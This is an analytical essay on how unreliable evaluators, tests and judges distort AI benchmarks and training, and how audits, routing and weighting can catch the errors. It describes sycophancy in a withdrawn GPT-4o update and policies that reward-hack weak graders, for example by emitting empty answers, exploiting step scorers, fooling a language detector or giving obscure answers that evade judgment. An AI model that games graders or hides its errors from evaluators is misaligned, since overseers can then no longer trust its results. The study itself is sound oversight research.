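Some of the broken problems in SWE-bench Pro have tests that are too lenient, so incomplete fixes pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents. If the engineers were right, the agents missed many errors of the kind that a policy could exploit. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so if 30% of the problems are broken, the model with that score must have passed broken problems that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Lenient tests could explain most of these passes,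 and memorized solutions could explain the rest.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a program checks the final answers. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Together, these were 42% of the original set, about four times the cautious estimate.

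After the correction, scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This suggests that the old version had mostly rejected correct answers, about equally for all models. Comparing models with each other could not have revealed such errors. Some had probably gone uncorrected for 18 months, since OpenAI was already claiming a score of 25% on the benchmark in December 2024, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

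| Benchmark | How long the errors stood | What exposed them | Share of problems found faulty | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | Slowing progress, then a review of problems that o3 often failed | At least 16% | Rejects correct solutions |
| SWE-bench Pro | At least 8 months | An automated filter, then agents and engineers | About 30% | Mostly rejects correct solutions, sometimes accepts incomplete ones |
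| FrontierMath | About 18 months for the older problems | A review assisted by AI, then people | 42% | Mostly rejects correct answers |

False negatives may make up most of the known errors partly because they are easier to notice. When a capable model keeps failing a problem, someone eventually asks why, but few people investigate a problem that models pass.

### Checkers used in training

Audits have found that training checkers both approve wrong answers and reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers rarely approve a wrong answer but reject many right ones. Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by such checkers were correct, usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Correcting these false negatives raised the trained policy's score from 51.8 to 54.5, so the errors had done some harm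 but had not ruined the training.

Tests for computer code tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. Researchers used an automated attacker to look for fixes that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It succeeded on 28.5% of sampled problems from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI had looked mainly for tests that were too strict. It also succeeded on at least 25% of sampled problems from R2E-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training. The samples contained only 49 and 20 problems, respectively, so the first figure is uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction and the second by more.

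Adding stricter tests can cause new errors. When the same researchers had a language model write tests to repair the faulty problems, 61.9% of its attempts rejected even the original, correct fix. A developer who added such tests without checking them would go from accepting wrong fixes to rejecting correct ones.

Language models used as judges are often easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that used answers consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B approved these empty answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. A policy trained with a judge that had this weakness came to output the words "Thought Process:" 94% of the time.

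### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a grading error affected ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had updated its underlying model, GPT-4o, and the new version was very sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

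OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI had tested each change separately and found it beneficial, but it believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

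Before the launch, OpenAI checked the model in several ways:

- Its automated tests of behavior and ability generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the experts who talked to the model thought its behavior felt "slightly" off. Several were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.
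- None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

OpenAI had to decide whether the experts' impressions alone were reason enough to hold back the update. It launched because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), an AI blogger, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting tests and user trials overrule the experts.

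The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The users who pressed thumbs-up presumably did not consider themselves poor judges, so their errors entered training as ordinary approval. The trial could not correct these errors because it also relied on users' ratings, preferences and habits. In effect, OpenAI checked the model partly with the same kind of evaluator that had trained it. In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback.

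However, OpenAI had recognized part of the gap. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and before the launch its experts sensed that the model was "slightly off". But their doubts came after the thumbs-up labels had shaped the model, so nobody had marked those labels as unreliable before training used them. The objection was also vague, while the numbers were favorable. The incident therefore supports the claim only in part, because nobody identified the error during training, but OpenAI later overruled a partial warning. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such warnings, even when the numbers look good.

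In this account of its own mistake, OpenAI gives no figures for how much sycophancy increased or how much of the increase came from the new reward signal, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

### What a clean random sample proves

An auditor can look for errors that nobody has flagged by checking verdicts chosen at random. If the evaluator errs on a share e of all items, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of n is

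P(no errors found) = (1 − e)^n

A random sample of n items has about a 5% chance of containing no errors when the error rate is about 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an auditor checks 300 random items and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% or more would produce an error-free sample at most 4.9% of the time. If the auditor finds one error, the corresponding limit is about 1.6%. The size of the collection hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

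OpenAI could have applied this to SWE-bench Pro. Its filter left 445 problems unflagged, and the later reviews did not cover them. If reviewers had checked 100 of these at random and found nothing wrong, that would have suggested that fewer than about 13 of the 445 were broken.

The rule assumes that the auditor recognizes every error in the sample. If the auditor recognizes only a share d, the limit becomes

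e < 3 / (n × d)

If an auditor who notices one error in ten finds none in a sample of 300 items, this shows only that the error rate is probably below 10%. If the auditor has the same blind spot as the evaluator and notices none of its errors, a clean sample of any size provides no evidence about the error rate. Even careful reviewers can miss many flaws. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified for overly specific tests and incomplete descriptions, but they missed at least 82 of these or similar flaws.

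An audit before training can also miss a grader's blind spot if the outputs that fall into it are rare until training makes them common. If 0.1% of a policy's outputs fall into the blind spot, a random sample of 300 will contain none of them 74% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an AI verifier correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. They suspect that audits on fixed outputs therefore understate grading errors in training, but nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

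Once an error has spread, an audit during training needs far fewer items to detect it. In another experiment they describe, five out of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers, and this habit became established within about 170 steps. Reading a handful of outputs after that point would have revealed it. But an audit had to come early enough to stop the run, so several small audits would have been more useful than a single large one at the start. Zhou's hidden comparison with the correct answers during self-judged training worked this way, while the experiments by Egashira and colleagues show that trusted checks sometimes have to be very frequent to prevent a collapse.

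### Reviewing answers that nobody flagged

A developer can train a second model as an auditor and have people review only the answers it flags. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from the economics of law enforcement to show why such an auditor may stop checking answers. In the paper's model, a solver gives answers and an auditor decides which to investigate. An investigation reveals whether the answer was right.

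The auditor gains a reward for each error it catches, pays a cost for each investigation, and pays a penalty for each false alarm. Investigating is worthwhile for the auditor only if

solver's accuracy < (reward for a catch − cost of investigating) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

Suppose an auditor model earns 1 point for catching a solver model's wrong answer, loses 0.1 for each investigation and loses another 0.3 for a false alarm. Once the solver is right more than 69% of the time, the auditor loses points on average by investigating, so it learns to stop investigating. Nothing then discourages the solver from giving persuasive wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the two models do not settle into a stable balance, so they use a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards. In programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations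 by up to 52%.

Agarwal and colleagues call a wrong answer that the auditor misses a silent failure. In an example, they assign −1 to a silent failure, +0.5 to a wrong answer that the auditor catches, and +0.1 to cases where the solver declines to answer. This ranking matches the claim that unrecognized errors are worse than recognized ones, but it is an assumption about what a developer wants, not a result of the experiment.

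Reviewing a random share of the unflagged answers is a simpler safeguard, because it does not depend on what the auditor finds worthwhile. The same model gives an idea of how large the share has to be. A persuasive wrong answer stops paying off for the solver when

share reviewed × penalty for being caught > extra reward for a persuasive wrong answer

If the extra reward is 0.2 points and the solver loses 2 points when caught, reviewing slightly more than 10% of answers makes the expected penalty larger than the reward. If reviewers recognize only half of the errors they see, they have to review more than 20%. If they share the solver's misconceptions and recognize none, no amount of review will help. Developers can also use random review to learn how often the auditor misses errors, which they can't do by reviewing only flagged answers.

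### Paying people to find confident errors

Random review is good for estimating an error rate but inefficient for finding rare errors. In the earlier example of hateful web pages, it can take 20,000 inspections to find one page that the classifier wrongly passed. Attenberg and colleagues therefore created a game called Beat the Machine, in which they asked people recruited online to submit web pages that a classifier would get wrong. Trusted reviewers then confirmed the mistakes.

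Attenberg and colleagues needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, players waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers had the classifier respond immediately. Players then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had labeled hateful, because these were much easier to find than the hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore made the search for missed hateful pages a separate task and paid players according to the classifier's confidence, with up to 50 cents for a mistake made with full confidence and much less for one where the classifier had been unsure.

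They compared the game with a standard quality check that samples pages evenly across all levels of the classifier's confidence.

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the standard check | Errors among pages submitted in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |

The two methods differed even more in the severity of the errors they found. In about a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, while the standard check mostly found pages on which the classifier had been nearly undecided. For each hate speech error found, players were paid roughly 50 cents at most, and about four submissions had to be checked. Random inspection, even at one cent per page, would cost about $200 for each missed hateful page it found.

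Players went looking for the classifier's mistakes, so the 27% is not an estimate of its error rate. A developer needs a random sample to estimate that rate, and a game like this to learn what the rare errors look like. Attenberg and colleagues also found that the errors seemed to form coherent groups, so finding one might lead a developer to many similar ones.

Researchers now often use models in place of the players. The attacker that looked for faulty fixes to SWE-bench Verified problems succeeded on 18.4% of them with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. An attacker can also find errors that a policy would probably never discover. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers who searched for the words that best fooled AI judges got false positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 tests. With more realistic wording, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most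 23% for those based on Qwen or Gemma. Such attacks show that a blind spot exists, but only an audit during training can show whether the policy is using it.

### Errors missing from the record

These audits and the GPT-4o incident cover only errors that somebody eventually found, so they cannot show how common undetected errors are or how much harm they do. They may also make errors seem shorter-lived than they are, because the 18 months that flaws went unnoticed in SWE-bench Verified applies only to the flaws OpenAI has discovered. Users exposed the GPT-4o problem within days because excessive flattery is easy to notice in conversation. If the update had made the model subtly worse at medical advice, most users could not have noticed.

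Comparing two independent reviews gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 verdicts. The first finds 60 errors and the second finds 50, with 30 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 60 errors, so if they worked independently, the second probably found about half of all errors, which puts the total at about 100. Together they found 80 different errors, so about 20 remain undetected.

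OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro cannot provide such an estimate for the whole benchmark, because both covered only problems that the same filter had flagged. The method also misses errors that neither reviewer can recognize. If the 1,000 verdicts contained another 100 such errors, the reviewers' counts would be the same, and they would still estimate a total of 100.

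## Items evaluators flag: what rerouting gains and what exclusion costs

An audit cannot count errors that no reviewer recognizes, but developers can act on items that evaluators flag. The claim that unrecognized incompetence is more dangerous assumes that acting on flags helps and that the drawbacks are acceptable. Sending flagged items to a better evaluator has measurable benefits. Leaving them out of training is cheaper but has drawbacks that are easy to overlook.

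### Sending doubtful items to another evaluator

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided fact-checking between people and an AI rater. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of verdicts that agreed with that answer as its confidence.

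The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The percentages imply roughly these numbers of errors:

| AI rater's confidence | Sentences | Errors by the AI rater alone | Errors after routing |
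|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 125 | 125 |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 111 | 80 |
| All | 1,918 | 236 | 205 |

The AI rater flagged 15% of the sentences as doubtful, and these included nearly half of its errors. Nobody rechecked the other 125 errors, so even if people had judged every flagged sentence perfectly, overall accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because it worked about as well as any on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller. They measured only the accuracy of the labels and did not train a model on them. People could answer "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions discouraged this and the researchers scored it as an error, so we can learn little from the experiment about how well people would refer items themselves.

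Showing people the AI rater's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. When people also saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unassisted people on the sentences it had misjudged. A second evaluator is less useful if the first evaluator's mistake influences their judgment.

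Developers can also route items by the kind of mistake an evaluator tends to make. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers rarely approve a wrong answer but reject many right ones, so mainly their rejections need rechecking. Gupta and Joshi report that consulting a small model only after a rejection raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but they did not report how often the small model approved wrong answers.

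Routing can also limit how much a policy exploits an unreliable evaluator. *VeriGate* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also describe, used a model that scores the individual steps of a solution. When its scores served as the reward for whole answers, the policy learned to exploit them, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Consulting the scoring model only when every answer to a question had failed avoided this.

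### Correct labels for a fifth of the problems

Rerouting is harder when a developer can check only a few items. *When Self-Belief Misleads* studies this problem in models that train on their own majority votes. The researchers used about 17,400 mathematics problems, limiting themselves to correct answers for 20% of them and labeling the rest by majority vote.

They tried choosing the 20% at random, choosing the problems on which the model's answers disagreed most, and choosing those where the model gave its own answers the lowest probability. Training still collapsed with all three methods, even in a preliminary comparison that restricted each method to problems with wrong majority labels. Correcting some wrong labels was not enough to prevent collapse, so it mattered which ones they corrected.

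The collapse largely stopped when they chose problems by how much the correct label would change training. For each problem, they calculated the advantages of the model's answers twice, once with the majority label and once with the correct one, and measured the distance between the results:

gap = √(sum over answers of (advantage with correct label − advantage with majority label)²)

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times, giving the same wrong answer five times and the right answer three times. The correct label reverses every advantage, so the gap is 5.7, the maximum for eight answers. If none of the eight is right, the correct label gives them all the same reward. The model then learns nothing from the problem instead of learning the wrong answer, and the gap is 2.8. A correct label is therefore most valuable when the model is usually wrong but sometimes right.

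Calculating the gap requires the correct answer, so the researchers used the labels they had already bought to train two small classifiers, one to predict whether the majority answer is right and the other to predict the gap. For three of the four models, the method kept the majority labels predicted to be most reliable (25% of problems), bought correct labels for 20%, and dropped the other 55%. For the smallest model, it kept only 10% and dropped 70%. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

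| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| 20% correct, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| 20% correct, most disagreement | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 25.5 |
| 20% correct, largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 27.6 |
| 20% correct, largest predicted gap, doubtful rest dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 |
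| All correct | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 |

Choosing the problems with the most disagreement was no better overall than choosing at random. A likely reason is that looking where a model is least certain misses its confident errors, as Attenberg and colleagues argued for classifiers.

The practical method in the fifth row combines targeted labels with exclusion, so its success isn't due to targeting alone. Exclusion clearly helped, since every way of choosing problems, even random choice, did better when the researchers dropped all the majority votes and trained only on the correct labels. Targeting without exclusion, in the fourth row, helped three of the four models.

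Other researchers have found cheaper sources of correct labels. Gupta and Joshi describe *JURY-RL* (2026), in which a formal proof had to confirm the majority answer. Three models trained this way did about as well as when they were trained with correct answers. In one comparison, the averages over nine tests were 35.40 and 35.56. They also report that inspecting 16 sample programs for each programming problem with lenient tests predicted where training would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these false approvals.

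### What a model learns about the questions left out

If evaluators flag mostly hard questions and a developer drops them, the policy trains on easier ones. How it handles hard questions then depends on how far that training generalizes. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, lists asking people only easy questions as an existing proposal for dealing with unreliable judgments, but describes its practicality as unclear.

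An experiment in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives an idea of how much a model can learn from easier questions. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of three mathematics tests, then tested each trained version on all three. In place of an answer key, training used majority votes weighted by a checking tool. MATH-500 is the easiest of the three tests and AIME 2024 the hardest.

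| Trained on | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the tests | 7.7% | 32.7% |
| MATH-500 | 14.7% | 74.6% |
| AMC | 15.1% | 70.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.8% | 68.0% |

Training on MATH-500 produced about half of the improvement on AIME that training on AIME did. Training on AIME produced 84% of the possible improvement on MATH-500. In this case, leaving out the hard questions (AIME) lost more improvement than leaving out the easy ones (MATH-500). But the model trained on AIME was tested on the same 30 questions it was trained on, which probably exaggerates that loss.

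Models may generalize better when the excluded questions are only slightly harder than the training questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* also used logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. The training puzzles had three to seven characters. After training with correct labels, Qwen3-1.7B solved 8.1% of eight-character puzzles, up from none before training. This was close to its 6.8% on seven-character puzzles, though it solved 40% of three-character puzzles.

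With the method that dropped 55% of the mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored only one point lower on average than when trained on all the correct labels. Qwen3-4B scored four points lower on average, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 14.8% instead of 22.2%, so a small average loss can accompany a larger one on hard questions. The method also obtained correct labels for many difficult problems, so a developer who simply dropped everything doubtful might lose more.

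### Uneven exclusion

Exclusion can also affect some groups or topics more than others. In selective classification, a machine learning classifier abstains when its confidence is low. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining can widen the accuracy gap between groups even as it improves average accuracy.

Suppose an evaluator labels 1,000 answers in a common language and 100 in a rare one. It usually reports low confidence when it mislabels an answer in the common language, but high confidence when it mislabels one in the rare language. The developer then drops all low-confidence labels.

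| | Common language | Rare language | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels before exclusion | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Accuracy before exclusion | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Labels after exclusion | 800 | 70 | 870 |
| Accuracy after exclusion | 97.5% | 64% | 95% |

The developer sees average accuracy rise by seven points, while labels in the rare language become fewer and less accurate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* warns that abstention can seem to work well if nobody looks at the groups separately. It also found that abstention can work well when a model is already equally accurate for all groups. The paper studies classifiers, not evaluators used in training, and leaves to future work whether it is fair to exclude more items from some groups than others.

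The reliability of training checkers varies by subject and difficulty. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers recognized on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. Another checker wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A developer who excluded the kinds of questions these checkers grade unreliably would remove much of the science and many of the hardest questions.

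### Doubtful labels that still carry information

Dropping a flagged label also discards whatever the evaluator did know. An evaluator who is right about 70% of flagged items, with random errors, still gives training a useful signal, only a weaker one. If several evaluators judge an item independently, and correct and wrong outputs are equally common, the best weight for a vote that is right with probability p is

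weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A vote that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so it takes three or four of the 70% votes to equal one 95% vote. A vote that is right half the time gets zero, which is the same as dropping it. In a blind spot, where an evaluator might be right only 30% of the time, the weight is −0.85, and the developer should count the vote as evidence for the opposite verdict. Weighting therefore requires an estimate of how often the evaluator is right about the items it flags.

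*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* compared weighting with exclusion. A model wrote 64 solutions to each question. A small verifier then turned each solution into a Python program, ran it, and checked whether the result matched the solution's answer. Verified answers counted more in the majority vote that determined the training label.

The verifier was right about 73% to 75% of the time, mostly because it rejected so many wrong answers. Only 25% to 39% of the answers it verified were right. Its verdicts were still informative, since the reported rates for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B imply that about 25% of verified answers were right, compared with 9% of unverified ones.

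Weighted votes produced better policies than ordinary majority votes in all 15 combinations of five models and three tests, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. Many of these differences were within the variation between runs. But if weighting had no effect, the chance of it winning all 15 comparisons would be 1 in 32,768 if they were independent, and somewhat higher here because they share models and tests. Counting only verified answers was less reliable and could make the results worse.

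Suppose 20 answers to a question give the right result and 8 give the same wrong one, and the verifier passes two of the right answers and three of the wrong ones. If only verified answers count, the wrong result wins three votes to two. But if each verified answer counts for five votes and each unverified one for one, the right result wins 28 to 20.

Weighting votes did not help when the verifier was too weak. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters often printed the answer it was supposed to check, and the average score fell from 15.7% with ordinary votes to 14.3% with weighted ones. With a reliable logic tool, weighting raised accuracy on two-character logic puzzles from 48.6% to 78.5%. These experiments excluded or discounted individual votes on a question, so they do not show whether excluding whole questions would have done the same damage.

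Developers can also discount judgments from people. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the formula that predicts which of two outputs a person will prefer, according to how well the person can be expected to judge them. One way to do this is to multiply both scores by a reliability factor β:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B))

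If A scores two points higher than B, the ordinary formula (β = 1) predicts that the person will choose A 88% of the time. With β = 0.25 the prediction is 62%, so choosing B is less surprising and changes the scores less. With β = 0 the choice has no effect. The workshop paper reports that, in a setting where unreliable judgments were likely, its adjustment produced reward models that gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy.

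People's own confidence could be used to set β, but experiments with physicians and other evaluators give reason to doubt that it would be accurate. *Cognitive Science*, part of AISI's research agenda, lists as an open problem whether weighting judgments by the confidence people express would improve training. It suggests giving less weight either to a person's less confident choices or to all the choices of people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

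### Answers that nobody can judge

During training, a policy can change which of its answers evaluators flag. Suppose a developer gives +1 for an approved answer, −1 for a rejected one and 0 when the evaluator abstains. A policy with a 30% chance of being right expects

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

from a clear answer, and 0 from one that nobody can judge. If the policy can't improve its chance of being right, training favors the obscure answer. With a drift penalty of strength 0.1, the difference of 0.4 multiplies the odds of an obscure answer by about 55, so such answers would rise from 1% of the policy's output to 36%.

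A clear answer earns more on average only if

chance of being right > (1 + reward for abstention) / 2

When abstention gives a reward of 0, a clear answer has a higher expected reward than an obscure one only if its chance of being right is above 50%. At −0.5, the threshold falls to 25%. A reward of −1 removes the incentive to be obscure, but it penalizes correct answers that are hard to judge as much as wrong ones. Giving flagged answers half reward, as in the earlier examples, creates the same incentive as a reward of 0 does here, since both are midway between the rewards for approval and rejection.

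Agarwal and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a model to solve programming problems without an auditor and allowed it to decline problems. The model openly declined almost all of them, whereas a policy that provokes abstention would have to write answers that confuse the evaluator. Policies can learn to affect how a program classifies their answers. OLMo, for example, filled its answers with English words, which misled a language detector. Neither case involved an evaluator that abstained because it could not judge an answer, so the size of this risk is unknown.

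Excluding whole questions removes the policy's incentive to be obscure, provided the developer chooses them before seeing the policy's answers. No answer to an excluded question can then earn reward. The developer could choose the questions by topic or based on an earlier audit of the evaluator.

Excluding a question whenever the evaluator can't judge one of its answers is less effective than rerouting. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages the obscure answer, and it doesn't penalize the policy's clear mistakes on that question. It still penalizes clear mistakes on other questions, so obscure answers can make up a growing share of the policy's errors. Exclusion can also remove much of the training data. If evaluators independently fail to judge one answer in ten and the policy gives eight answers per question, the developer loses 57% of the questions.

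### When an excluded gap goes unrecognized again

Suppose evaluators flag 20% of a policy's answers, and the policy is right on only 40% of those but 90% of the rest. A developer who excludes the flagged answers reports 90% accuracy, although the true figure is 80%. If training then makes half of the answers impossible to judge, the reported figure can stay at 90% while true accuracy falls to 65%. Someone who sees only the reported figure has no more warning than if the evaluators had never flagged anything.

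A system that decides which items need checking can also leave its own mistakes undetected. The classifiers in *When Self-Belief Misleads* learn from correct labels that the researchers buy, but only for problems the method already flags as suspect. If the method wrongly classifies a majority label as reliable, training uses that label and nothing corrects the classifier. If it drops a problem, nobody finds out whether the majority answer was right. Buying a few labels for randomly chosen problems among both the accepted and dropped ones would reveal such mistakes.

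Developers can keep a gap visible by reporting how many items they excluded from each topic and group, along with the accuracy on the remaining items. They can also send a random sample of excluded items to a more trustworthy evaluator. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate accuracy on those items to within about 10 percentage points. If nobody can judge the excluded items, developers can give only a range for overall accuracy. If accuracy is 90% on the items that evaluators can judge, the range is 72% to 92% when developers exclude a fifth of the items, and 45% to 95% when they exclude half.

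## Safety engineering: detected and undetected failures

Engineers who design emergency systems for chemical plants and oil platforms have to plan for equipment that fails without anyone noticing. A valve that should shut off gas in an emergency may sit unused for years. If it seizes up, no one will know until someone tests it or needs it. Engineers have calculated how much more dangerous such a hidden failure is than one that sets off an alarm, so their field offers a precedent for the claim that evaluator incompetence is more dangerous when it goes unrecognized.

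IEC 61508, the international standard for these systems, classifies failures by their effect and by whether they are detected. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains the categories using definitions from the standard's version for the process industry. A failure is dangerous if it impedes or disables the safety action, as when the valve can't close. It is safe if it triggers the action needlessly, which mostly costs money. A detected failure is immediately obvious or shows up in normal operation or automatic diagnostics, while an undetected one stays hidden. Engineers still call a failure undetected if a scheduled test later finds it, according to course notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university.

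In training, a false positive is the closest parallel to a dangerous failure, while a false negative is more like a valve that closes for no reason.

### How long a failure stays hidden

A hidden failure can begin at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. If failures are rare and each test finds all of them, then

share of time unprotected ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

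If a component has one dangerous failure per million hours and only a test every 8,760 hours (a year) can reveal it, the component spends an average of 0.44% of the time in a failed state, which is the failure rate times half the test interval. If diagnostics detect the failure at once and a technician repairs it in 8 hours, the share is the failure rate times 8 hours, or 0.0008%. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so the difference, a factor of about 550, comes entirely from how long the failure lasts.

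| How the failure comes to light | Average duration | Share of time unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, with repair in 8 hours | 8 hours | 0.0008% |
| Monthly test | 365 hours | 0.04% |
| Yearly test | 4,380 hours | 0.44% |
| Never, over a service life of 20 years | About 10 years | About 8% |

The yearly test and the 8-hour repair are conventional assumptions, and IEC (1997), a draft of the standard, already contained tables based on them. But the ratio depends as much on repair time as on detection. If the spare part takes six months to arrive and the plant keeps running, a detected failure leaves it unprotected for as long as an undetected one does on average. Operators who know about the failure, though, can choose to shut the plant down. Similarly, flagging an output that the evaluator can't judge helps training only if the developer reroutes, discounts or drops it.

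The lower figure is also better than anyone could demonstrate in practice. Lundteigen considers it generally unrealistic to claim that a safety system will be unavailable less than 0.001% of the time. At that level, causes the formula omits would matter more.

### Failures that the test misses

The formula assumes that a yearly test reveals every hidden failure. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test may be impractical or even dangerous. If the test reveals only 90% of hidden failures and the other 10% remain until the equipment is 20 years old, the system is unprotected about 1.3% of the time instead of 0.44%. The failures that the test misses account for more than two-thirds of the unprotected time.

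Some failures come from mistakes in design or installation, so they recur whenever the same conditions do. For example, Lundteigen notes that a smoke detector in the wrong place may never detect smoke, although nothing in it is broken. A technician who tests it by releasing smoke directly underneath would find that it works. Lundteigen expects these systematic faults to contribute most to failures in practice, although manufacturers leave them out of their published failure rates.

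Backup equipment has a similar weakness. If either of two identical valves can stop the gas and they fail independently, the formula becomes

share of time unprotected ≈ (failure rate × test interval)² / 3

With a yearly test, this gives 0.0026%, about 170 times better than a single valve. But both valves may have the same undersized motor. If 10% of failures have a shared cause that disables both valves, the figure rises to 0.046%, less than ten times better than a single valve. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, much as judges' shared errors limit what a panel can achieve.

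Engineers can redesign equipment to make hidden failures detectable or safe. Many industrial sensors report their readings as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. A broken wire carries no current, so operators can't mistake it for a low reading. If a valve needs power to stay open, a power cut closes it. Similarly, the "can't tell" button in OpenAI's 2017 experiment kept an evaluator's lack of an answer from looking like an answer. These designs work only for failures that somebody anticipated.

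### Missing symbols and wrong symbols

Coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, has an exact result on how much it helps to know which symbols in a message are damaged. A code adds extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair it. The code's minimum distance d is the smallest number of positions in which two different valid encoded messages can differ.

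Suppose some symbols are missing and the receiver can see which ones. If at most d − 1 are missing, only one valid message fits the rest, because any other would differ from it in at least one of the remaining positions. If t symbols are wrong and the receiver can't see which, the received message differs from the true one in t positions and from any other valid message in at least d − t. The true message is therefore certain to be the closest only if t is smaller than d − t, or

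number of wrong symbols < d / 2

A widely used code adds 32 symbols to every 223 symbols of data, which gives it a minimum distance of 33. It can restore up to 32 missing symbols but correct only 16 wrong ones.

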